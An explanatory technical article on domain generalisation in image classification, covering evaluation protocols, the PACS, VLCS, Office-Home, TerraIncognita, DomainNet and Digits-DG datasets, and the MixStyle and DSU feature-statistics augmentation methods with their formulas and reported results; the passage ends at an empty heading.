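# MixStyle, DSU, RSC and CIRL: how four domain generalisation methods work, what they share, and where their gains fail to transfer

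## Training on some domains and testing on another

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it still works on data from a source it was not trained on. Each source is called a domain, which is a set of data collected under the same conditions, such as pencil sketches or slides from one hospital. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and classifiers often fail when that assumption is false. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image recogniser that labelled cows correctly on an Alpine pasture but missed them or labelled them poorly on a beach. Grass was presumably a good predictor of cows in its training photographs.

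Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, define the task as follows. There are $M$ source domains. Domain $j$ supplies $n_j$ labelled examples $(x_i^{(j)}, y_i^{(j)})$ from a distribution $P_j(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels. The target domain has its own distribution $P_{te}$, different from all $M$ of the others. Given a loss $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, the aim is to find the function $f$ that solves

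$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

This average is over a distribution from which the learner has no sample. The definition doesn't relate $P_{te}$ to the source distributions, so the training data are of no use without a further assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that every algorithm for the task has to assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the source and target domains. Algorithms differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it, and nobody can test the assumption before target data are available.

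Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the learner also has examples from the target domain, usually without labels, and can measure how they differ from the source data. However, every new domain requires another round of data collection and adaptation, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation*. The two literatures share methods and datasets, so some of the benchmarks below come from papers on adaptation.

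The baseline for every method is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the source data, ignores which domain an example came from, and minimises the average training loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} \ell\big(f(x_i^{(j)}),y_i^{(j)}\big), \qquad N=\sum_{j=1}^{M} n_j .$$

Some papers call it DeepAll or "vanilla" training. Implementations differ in how they weight the domains. The formula above gives a large domain more weight than a small one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, give the domains equal weight by averaging within each domain first and then across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's code takes one small batch from each source domain at every step, which also gives the domains equal weight if the batches are the same size.

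In image classification, $f$ consists of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a classifier on those features, usually a single linear layer. The backbone is nearly always pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Holding out a domain and choosing a model

Researchers test these methods by leaving one domain out. With photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they train on the first three and test on sketches, then repeat the process with each of the other domains as the test domain. The main result is the mean of the four accuracies. Each run produces a separate model, often with its own hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not adjust). Yu and colleagues object that this does not closely match real use, where one model has to cope with many unfamiliar domains.

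Training produces many candidate models, one for each combination of hyperparameters and saved checkpoint. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers choose among them using a validation set from the test distribution, but in domain generalisation they have no such set.

Training-domain validation selects a model using source data and no target data. The researcher splits every source domain, say 80% for training and 20% for validation, pools the validation parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that models rank similarly on the source and target domains, which may not hold when the shift between them is large.

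Oracle selection picks the model by its accuracy on the target domain. This leaks test information into training, and unlimited access would make the evaluation meaningless, since one could simply train on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle figures under restrictions, but warn that they do not consider this valid benchmarking. They allow each algorithm 20 evaluations on the target, one for each hyperparameter setting, and consider only the final checkpoint of each run. The resulting figure can still be too high, because the choice used target data, or too low, because the limit leaves fewer candidates.

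They found that many earlier papers did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, so readers cannot rule out that the target domain influenced the choice. Differences in tuning can then be mistaken for differences between algorithms. Information about the target can also leak in more subtly, even with training-domain validation. Yu and colleagues note that researchers can use target accuracies from earlier experiments to narrow the hyperparameter range, then run an apparently clean search within it.

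Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is a rule for selecting hyperparameters that has a name confusingly similar to the test protocol's. It holds out each *source* domain in turn, picks the hyperparameters with the best average performance on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the source domains. The real target domain is not used at any stage.

### The datasets

Six image datasets recur in papers on the four methods. The counts for the first five come from DomainBed, the shared test code that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released.

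| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | style |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | the habits of whoever collected the photographs |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real-world | 65 | 15,588 | style, background, viewpoint |
| TerraIncognita | four camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | location and background |
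| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | style |
| Digits-DG | MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN, SYN | 10 | 24,000 | font, background, image quality |

Nearly every paper uses PACS. Li and colleagues built it because they found the existing benchmarks, which contained only photographs, too easy. To compare it with VLCS, they averaged the network features of each domain, turned the averages into probability distributions, and measured the distance between the source and target distributions. The distance was much larger in PACS. The dataset has seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), and its domains differ in size, with 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches. Sketches are the hardest change of style, and holding them out also leaves the smallest training set, because it removes almost two fifths of the images.

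Li and colleagues also argued that sketches are a realistic target because they are scarce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt this, writing that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few. They suggest hospitals and cities as more useful domains.

VLCS combines four existing photograph collections. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) lists the shared classes as bird, car, chair, dog and person. The collections differ in the framing and selection of their subjects, not in medium.

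Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues assembled Office-Home from art and photography websites, clipart sites and Amazon product pages in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017). The shift between its domains is much smaller than in PACS, according to *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021). But Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday object, and the rarest in the art domain has only 15 images.

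TerraIncognita consists of pictures from camera traps, which are triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly varies within a domain but changes completely between domains. The mix of species also differs between locations, and many animals are blurred, distant or partly hidden by vegetation. Beery and colleagues chose all 20 of their locations from the American Southwest to keep the fauna broadly the same. Their version has 57,868 images and 15 classes; DomainBed keeps four locations and ten classes. *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife recognition, has a 16-class version, so results reported on TerraIncognita are not always comparable.

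DomainNet is far larger than the other datasets. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected every domain except quickdraw by searching the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting". They paid 20 annotators to discard images that didn't fit, which took about 2,500 hours, and kept 423,500 of 1.2 million images. Quickdraw holds 500 drawings per class by players of an online game, each little more than a few pen strokes.

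Digits-DG has the smallest images and the simplest content. Zhou and colleagues drew 600 images per digit from each of four collections, which contain handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten digits blended with patches of colour (MNIST-M), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and computer-generated digits (SYN). They trained a small network on these images at 32 by 32 pixels, while the object datasets need a larger network.

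### Feature maps and residual stages

That larger network is usually a ResNet, a convolutional network whose blocks each add their input back to their output. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The stacked channels form the feature map, an array with $C$ channels, height $H$ and width $W$.

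A ResNet starts with an input stem that cuts height and width to a quarter and raises the channel count to 64 (*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018). Four stages of residual blocks follow. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the feature grid is 56 by 56 in the first stage, then 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. In ResNet-50, the stages contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks and end with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels (*X-volution*, 2021). ResNet-18 has the same grid sizes but fewer channels and shallower blocks. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over the grid and passes the result to the classifier.

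Some papers call the stages layers 1 to 4, others call them conv2 to conv5, and the MixStyle paper calls them residual blocks, res1 to res4, although each stage contains several such blocks.

### Channel statistics and image style

Write $x_{c,h,w}$ for the value of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of one image's feature map. The channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x_{c,h,w}-\mu_c)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

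After the first stage of ResNet-50, these feature statistics reduce about 800,000 numbers per image to 512 and discard information about where anything is in the picture.

Instance normalisation removes them. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns, one pair per channel:

$$\mathrm{IN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta .$$

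The more common batch normalisation takes its averages over a whole batch of images, so differences between one image and the next survive it. Adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, replaces the learned scale and shift with the statistics of a second image $y$:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in a photograph, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 in a sketch. A value of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above the mean, so AdaIN changes it to 0.7, which is one standard deviation above the sketch's mean. Doing this at every position keeps the photograph's spatial pattern but gives the channel the sketch's mean and standard deviation.

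The idea that these numbers carry style comes from research on style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another. In the original method, by Gatys and colleagues, the computer searches for an image that minimises a weighted sum of two losses; *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) sets out both. The content loss compares feature maps position by position at one layer, which holds objects in place. The style loss compares Gram matrices at five layers. A Gram matrix has an entry for each pair of channels $c$ and $d$, the average of their product over all positions:

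$$G_{cd} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{c,h,w}\,x_{d,h,w}.$$

The Gram matrix records which patterns are strong and which occur together, but not where they are. At first it was unclear why this information should capture style. In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising a standard distance between two distributions of features. On this account, style transfer is a kind of domain adaptation in which a single image is the domain, and other summaries of the distribution should work too.

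The review *Neural Style Transfer* (2017) lists the channel mean and variance as one such summary, alongside the Gram matrix. The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are $G_{cc}=\mu_c^2+\sigma_c^2$, so the mean and variance determine the diagonal but don't capture how different channels combine.

Results in style transfer supported this. In *Instance Normalization*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016) got markedly better pictures from a fast style-transfer network by replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation. They attributed the improvement to removing each image's own contrast. In *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017), Huang and Belongie interpreted instance normalisation more broadly, as removing style in general, and introduced AdaIN to put another image's style in its place.

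All of this concerns how generated pictures look. Changing the statistics will help a classifier only if they also differ between domains and the change leaves the label intact. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) give evidence for the first condition in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*. They plotted the statistics from the first residual stage of a ResNet-18 trained on PACS, and the four domains formed clearly separate clusters. The second condition is more of an assumption, because a channel that responds to the patches on a giraffe's coat will probably have a higher mean when the picture contains a giraffe, whatever the style.

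### Four methods, 2020 to 2022

RSC (representation self-challenging, 2020) mutes the features the classifier relies on most, so it has to learn from the others. MixStyle (2021) blends the channel means and standard deviations of two training images. DSU (domain shifts with uncertainty, 2022) draws new means and standard deviations from a Gaussian centred on the image's own. CIRL (causality-inspired representation learning, 2022) adds training losses based on assumptions about which properties of an image determine its label.

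## MixStyle: mixing the feature statistics of two images

MixStyle moves the channel means and standard deviations of one training image's feature map towards those of another training image, and keeps the first image's label. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account in *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, which extends the conference paper that introduced the method. The mixing happens inside the network, so it needs no image generator. It adds no trainable parameters, does not change the loss function, and is not used at test time.

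Channel statistics are linked to style. MixStyle sometimes passes a photograph of a dog to the later layers with the statistics of a cartoon, but keeps the label "dog". Those layers therefore gain little by relying on the statistics, and should do better on a domain whose statistics are unfamiliar.

### The algorithm

A MixStyle module sits after one or more early stages of the backbone. It takes the feature maps of a batch of images and processes them in five steps.

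1. For each feature map $x$, compute the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of every channel. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Shuffle the order of the batch, which gives every $x$ a partner $x'$ with statistics $\mu(x')$ and $\sigma(x')$.
3. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each image from the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.1). All channels of the image share this weight.
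4. Mix the two sets of statistics:
$$\gamma_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(x'), \qquad \beta_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(x').$$
5. Scale and shift the normalised map with the mixed values:
$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x,x') = \gamma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta_{\text{mix}}.$$

A weight of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and a weight of 0 gives AdaIN, the complete swap used in style transfer.

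For example, a channel with four positions might hold the values 1, 3, 1, 3. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1, 1, −1, 1. If the partner's channel has mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and the weight is 0.9, the mixed mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The output is 1.2, 3.6, 1.2, 3.6. With a weight of 0.1, the same pair gives 2.8, 8.4, 2.8, 8.4, which is close to the 3, 9, 3, 9 of a complete swap. In every case the low and high values stay in the same positions.

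Both weights in this example are typical draws. The density of a Beta distribution with two equal parameters $\alpha$ is

$$p(\lambda) \propto \big[\lambda(1-\lambda)\big]^{\alpha-1}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the density is flat, and above 1 it peaks in the middle. Below 1 the exponent is negative, so the density grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0 or 1. For $\alpha = 0.1$, about 81% of draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and only about 10% between 0.25 and 0.75. Most images therefore keep nearly all of their own statistics or take nearly all of their partner's.

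The module is also active only half the time, chosen at random in each forward pass. Overall, an image that passes through one module has roughly a 20% chance of an almost complete swap, a 70% chance of coming out almost unchanged, and a 10% chance of a real blend.

MixStyle computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as usual in the forward pass but treats them as constants in the backward pass, so no gradient flows through them. Zhou and colleagues do this to stop training from erasing the effect of the augmentation. If gradients did flow through the statistics, the early layers would receive a signal about how to alter them and might learn to offset the mixing. With the statistics held constant, the module only rescales the gradient. In the example with weight 0.9, it multiplies the gradient at each position by 1.2.

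The second step has two versions. The one described above needs no domain labels, and an image's partner may come from its own domain. The other fills half of the batch from one source domain and half from another, then swaps the halves so that every image's partner comes from the other domain.

### Results on objects, people and a video game

For object recognition, Zhou and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with batches of 64 images. They averaged results over five random seeds. They placed the MixStyle modules after the first three stages for PACS and after the first two for Office-Home. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

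| Test domain | ERM | MixStyle without domain labels | MixStyle with domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: art painting | 77.0 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| PACS: cartoon | 75.9 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| PACS: photo | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| PACS: sketch | 69.2 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| **PACS: average** | 79.5 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| Office-Home: art | 58.9 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| Office-Home: clipart | 49.4 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| Office-Home: product | 74.3 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
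| Office-Home: real-world | 76.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| **Office-Home: average** | 64.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 |

The gain on PACS comes from paintings, cartoons and sketches. Photographs had little room for improvement, and the backbone had already been trained on many of them from ImageNet. On Office-Home, the average rises by 0.8 points without domain labels, only because clipart gains 4 points. The other three domains lose a little. With domain labels, the average hardly changes.

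The authors suggest that the domains of Office-Home differ more in viewpoint than in style. MixStyle rescales and shifts whole channels, so it cannot imitate a rotated object or a different camera angle. The conference paper reports that MixStyle raised average accuracy on Digits-DG from 73.7% to 76.5%.

In the same set-up on PACS, five common regularisation methods all scored below ERM, so a general benefit from adding noise to training would not explain MixStyle's result. Mixup, which blends the pixels of two images along with their labels, scored 78.5%. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, scored 76.8%, and DropBlock, which deletes patches of the feature map, scored 79.2%. MixStyle without domain labels scored 82.8%, the same as L2A-OT, an earlier method that trains a separate network to generate images in new styles and uses much more memory and time.

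MixStyle improved accuracy on PACS more when labels were scarce. It raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 69.7% with ten labelled images per class in each source domain, and from 54.8% to 61.1% with five. On Office-Home, the corresponding gains were 0.3 and 0.9 points.

Person re-identification means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. Zhou and colleagues trained on one of two collections, Market1501 (1,501 people, six cameras) and Duke (1,812 people, eight cameras), and tested on the other. The collections differ in background, lighting, resolution and viewpoint. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the correct matches rank near the top of the results.

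MixStyle raised the mAP of a ResNet-50 trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke from 19.3 to 23.8, and from 20.4 to 24.1 in the other direction. Both results are for mixing without domain labels, and using the labels changed them by less than one point. With OSNet, a network designed for re-identification, the gains were between 1.3 and 5 points. Random erasing, a standard re-identification method that blanks out rectangles of the image, lowered mAP in every comparison.

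CoinRun is a video game used to test whether a reinforcement learning agent can play levels it has not seen. The agents were trained on 500 levels and tested on new ones of the highest difficulty. Adding MixStyle to a baseline with weight decay and data augmentation raised the test score and made it vary less between runs. MixStyle also helped when combined with IBAC-SNI, a stronger method built for such agents. Domains are hard to define in a game like CoinRun, so only the version of MixStyle without domain labels applies.

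A more recent test on aerial images also favours MixStyle on average, though less evenly. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) combines three collections, UCM, AID and DFC15, and keeps six labels that occur in all of them, such as building, tree and ship. An image can have several labels. Almouradi and Aptoula trained a ResNet-50 on two collections and tested it on the third, with five seeds. MixStyle averaged 69.5 mAP against 66.5 for ERM. It gained 6.7 points on UCM and 3.1 on DFC15 but lost 0.7 on AID. AID contains images from many sensors at many resolutions, and Almouradi and Aptoula think its styles already overlap with those of the training collections.

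These scores come from researchers' own set-ups, and MixStyle's advantage is smaller when every method gets the same tuning.

### Why the last stage must be left alone

The choice of stages matters more than any other setting. Zhou and colleagues repeated two of their experiments with the modules at different stages, using the version without domain labels. The re-identification figures are for training on Market1501 and testing on Duke.

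| MixStyle after stages | PACS accuracy, ResNet-18 | Re-identification mAP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1, 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2, 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1, 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 75.6 | 10.2 |

Every placement of MixStyle beats the baseline except those that include the fourth and last stage, which fall well below it. Adding that stage to the best PACS configuration lowers accuracy by 7.2 points. In re-identification, including it reduces mAP to about half the baseline.

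"Domain Generalization with MixStyle" attributes this to the last stage's statistics encoding the label. In its plots, images cluster by domain in the first three stages but by class in the fourth.

The structure of the network makes this almost unavoidable. Because of the averaging that follows the last stage, the channel means are the only thing the classifier receives. A normalised channel has mean zero. If MixStyle acts just before the averaging, the classifier's input is therefore

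$$\beta_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(x'),$$

and the spatial pattern of the first image drops out completely. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the classifier gets the features of the partner together with the label of the first image. The weight is below 0.5 in half of the draws and the module is active half the time, so about a quarter of the training examples reach the classifier looking more like the partner than like themselves. In PACS the partner will sometimes belong to the same one of seven classes, and the label will still be right. In re-identification, training treats each of the hundreds of people as a class, so the partner is nearly always somebody else. That may be why the damage there is greater.

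*Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides consistent evidence from another field, the study of how to train a small network from a larger one when the original training images are unavailable. He, Chu and colleagues computed the channel means and standard deviations of individual images at four depths of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The statistics of different classes overlapped in the early stages and formed separate clusters in the late ones.

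They also generated artificial training images by matching the statistics at one block of the larger network at a time. Matching a shallow block did little to help the small network, but matching only the deepest block worked nearly as well as matching every block. The deep statistics must therefore contain most of the class information that this procedure can use.

The shift from style to label information is gradual, and where it happens depends on the task. Including the third stage adds 1.2 points on PACS but lowers re-identification performance by 1.8 points, plausibly because telling people apart depends on colour and texture, such as the colour of a coat, which the statistics also capture. Almouradi and Aptoula tested their own method, which mixes features only between images that share a label, at different stages. It worked best after the second stage alone, though they ran each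 setting only once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which stages will suit a new task.

The main PACS result uses the placement with the highest accuracy on the held-out PACS domains, so part of the 3.3-point gain may come from using target data to choose the placement. That choice is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because two of the other placements still gain more than 2 points.

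### Early statistics and the label

Stopping before the last stage doesn't guarantee that the statistics are free of label information. Unlike MixStyle, Moment Exchange (MoEx) treats feature statistics as carrying label information. In *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) also give one image the feature statistics of another, but they train the network to predict both labels, with a weight of 0.9 on the first image's label and 0.1 on the other's.

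With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, this lowered the error from 26.3% to 25.5%. Swapping the statistics but keeping only the first image's label, as MixStyle does, left the error at 26.3%. A network given only the first layer's statistics still classified images far better than chance.

These results apply only partly to MixStyle. The main version of MoEx takes the mean and standard deviation across channels at each position, so its statistics often show the object's outline. MixStyle averages over positions, which removes the outline. CIFAR-100 also has no separate domains, so protecting against domain changes brings no benefit there. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that swapping statistics always preserves the label. MixStyle's success on PACS shows only that the benefit outweighed any harm this caused.

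The averaging causes a different problem when an image contains several things. Almouradi and Aptoula describe an aerial view of a coast with ships, water and pavement. One mean and one standard deviation per channel cover the whole scene, so a swap can give the ships the dark, even look of open water from another image. To prevent this, they compute separate statistics for each label's region and mix them only with those from regions of the same kind. This version averaged 71.0 mAP, 1.5 points more than ordinary MixStyle.

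The mean and standard deviation also leave out much about how a channel's values are distributed. *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) describes differences between groups of brain scans that these two statistics do not capture. It extends MixStyle with skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are.

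### Where the benefit comes from

On PACS, mixing the statistics gave 82.8%, against 82.1% for always replacing them, as AdaIN does, with a standard deviation of about half a point on each figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of styles that mixing creates between two images.

Blending seems to matter little in MixStyle compared with sometimes giving an image markedly different statistics. Raising the Beta parameter $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 produces more intermediate blends, yet accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.7%. Shuffling the batch afresh at each module, rather than keeping the same image pairs throughout, raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

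The choice of images that supply the statistics matters more. In the conference paper, Zhou and colleagues tried drawing each training batch from a single domain, so that an image could mix only with others from the same domain. This raised accuracy on PACS about one point above the baseline. Mixing only between domains gained 4.2 points over the baseline, and shuffling without regard to domain gained 3.3.

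Zhou and colleagues explain the apparently small effect of domain labels in the last figure by smaller styles within each domain, but random shuffling also mixes styles across domains. If a batch contains three domains in equal numbers, a random shuffle takes about two thirds of the partners from another domain. Two thirds of 4.2 plus one third of 1 is 3.1, which is close to the observed gain. The effects may not simply add, and filling a batch from one domain changes training in other ways too. Still, the simplest reading is that most of the benefit on PACS comes from visible differences between the source domains, and that random shuffling works because it usually pairs images from different domains.

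MixStyle depends on the variety already in its training data, because each mixed set of statistics lies on the straight line between those of two real images. The method can combine a dog's shape with a cartoon's statistics, but it cannot produce a mean higher than both of the original means. It does not directly cover a target domain whose statistics lie far outside the range of the sources, although a classifier that has learned to rely less on statistics may still handle such a domain better.

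With one source domain there is less to mix, and results in that setting are weaker. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report Fan and colleagues' objection that methods of this type rely on differences between training images and so cannot add much diversity to a typical single-source dataset. Fan and colleagues instead multiply each image's channel means and standard deviations by random factors drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1, which requires no partner image. They reported significantly better object detection on unfamiliar data when they applied this method to the first few layers.

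## DSU: drawing feature statistics from a Gaussian

MixStyle places each new mean and standard deviation on the line between those of two training images. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that this limits the variety of styles. An image's statistics can move only towards those of its partner, and no further than them, but an unseen domain may differ from the training images in another direction or by a larger amount. Their method, DSU, instead adds Gaussian noise to each channel's mean and standard deviation, in proportion to how much that statistic varies across the batch.

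### From the batch to new statistics

DSU takes the feature maps of a batch of $B$ images and changes them in four steps.

1. For each feature map $x$, compute the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of every channel, as MixStyle does.
2. For each channel, measure the spread of the $B$ means and of the $B$ standard deviations. A bar marks an average over the batch:
$$s_\mu^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\mu(x_b)-\bar\mu\big)^2, \qquad s_\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\sigma(x_b)-\bar\sigma\big)^2.$$
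3. Draw $\epsilon_\mu$ and $\epsilon_\sigma$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, separately for each image and channel, and form the new statistics:
$$\beta(x) = \mu(x) + \epsilon_\mu s_\mu, \qquad \gamma(x) = \sigma(x) + \epsilon_\sigma s_\sigma.$$
4. Normalise the feature map and give it the new statistics:
$$\mathrm{DSU}(x) = \gamma(x)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta(x).$$

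In the MixStyle example, one image's channel held the values 1, 3, 1, 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and its partner's channel had mean 6 and standard deviation 3. If these two images make up the whole batch, the spread of the means is 2 and the spread of the standard deviations is 1. Draws of 0.5 and −0.5 give the first image a new mean of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and a new standard deviation of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The output is 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5. MixStyle cannot produce this output from the same pair, because its mixed standard deviation always lies between 1 and 3.

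DSU treats the spread as a guess at how far an unseen domain might shift each channel. Li, Dai and colleagues take the idea from research on image generators, where directions of large variation among features often correspond to meaningful changes in the picture. If the images in a batch are similar, the spread is small and DSU changes their features little. Fan and colleagues object that MixStyle adds little diversity when there is only one source domain. The same objection therefore applies to DSU, as Hofmeijer and colleagues report.

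A Gaussian has no upper or lower limit, so the new statistics can fall outside the range found in the training images. About a third of draws move a statistic by more than one spread, and about 5% by more than two. The formula also allows a negative standard deviation, which would turn a channel's high values into low ones. In the example, this happens for any draw below −1, or 16% of the time, but the example is extreme because its spread is as large as the standard deviation itself.

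Like MixStyle, DSU keeps the image's label, adds no trainable parameters and works only during training. But it acts at more places in the network. A ResNet gets six DSU modules: one after the first convolution, one after the max-pooling layer that follows, and one after each of the four stages. Each is active with probability 0.5, according to *Decentralized Domain Generalization with Style Sharing* (2025), so a forward pass uses three on average.

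MixStyle blocks gradients from flowing through the feature statistics, but DSU lets them through because it computes each new statistic as a differentiable function of the features and a separately drawn random number. DSU needs only a feature map with channels, and *PatchDSU* (2025) adapts it to recognising keywords in speech.

### Published results

Li, Dai and colleagues followed the MixStyle set-up for PACS. The table gives their main results. Higher is better in every row except the last.

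| Test | Backbone | Measure | ERM | MixStyle | DSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, average | ResNet-18 | accuracy | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Office-Home, average | ResNet-18 | accuracy | 64.4 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | ResNet-101 | mIoU | 37.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Market1501 to Duke | ResNet-50 | mAP | 25.8 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| Duke to Market1501 | ResNet-50 | mAP | 26.7 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | corruption error | 76.2 | – | 73.4 |

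On PACS, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.6% on art paintings, from 76.7% to 79.6% on cartoons and from 68.7% to 77.6% on sketches. The gain of 5.1 points over ERM is more reliable than the lead of 1.3 points over MixStyle. The MixStyle figures for PACS and Office-Home exactly match those in the MixStyle paper, so Li, Dai and colleagues presumably copied them instead of running MixStyle themselves.

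Accuracy on photographs fell from 96.4% to 95.8%. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining is the cause, because ordinary training preserves more of what the backbone learned from ImageNet's photographs, which helps on a test of photographs, while DSU trains it on a wider range of styles. Their Office-Home results fit this explanation, with accuracy falling by 1.1 points on real-world images and 0.1 on product images but rising by 6.5 on clipart. They did not test the explanation, for example by starting from a backbone without pretraining.

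GTA5 to Cityscapes is a semantic segmentation test, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. The network trains on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto 5 and is tested on real photographs, mostly of German cities. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over classes. Li, Dai and colleagues think DSU suits this task because it centres its changes on the original statistics, which preserves detail.

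The gain depends heavily on the training data. *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the DSU paper, also reports results for training on Synthia, another collection of artificial street scenes. With Synthia, DSU raised mIoU on Cityscapes by only 1.5 points, from 32.4 to 33.9, compared with 6.1 for GTA5. The paper also tests DSU on a ResNet-50 trained to locate animals' joints. When the training and test animals came from the same family, mAP rose by 1.2 points for cattle and their relatives, 3.4 for deer and 1.7 for horses.

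Whether DSU beats MixStyle in person re-identification depends on the code used. Li, Dai and colleagues ran every method in a framework with a stronger baseline than MixStyle's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Domain Generalization with Correlated Style Uncertainty*, 2022) repeated the Market1501 to Duke test in MixStyle's own framework with a ResNet-50, where DSU scored 21.2 mAP and MixStyle scored 23.8.

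ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet test pictures. Its score averages the errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. DSU helped with most corruptions, especially pixelation, where the error fell from 76 to 65, but did slightly worse on motion blur. It also improved accuracy on familiar data. The error on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 23.8% to 23.4%, and accuracy on the PACS source domains rose from 95.4% to 96.2%.

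### Why the size of the noise matters

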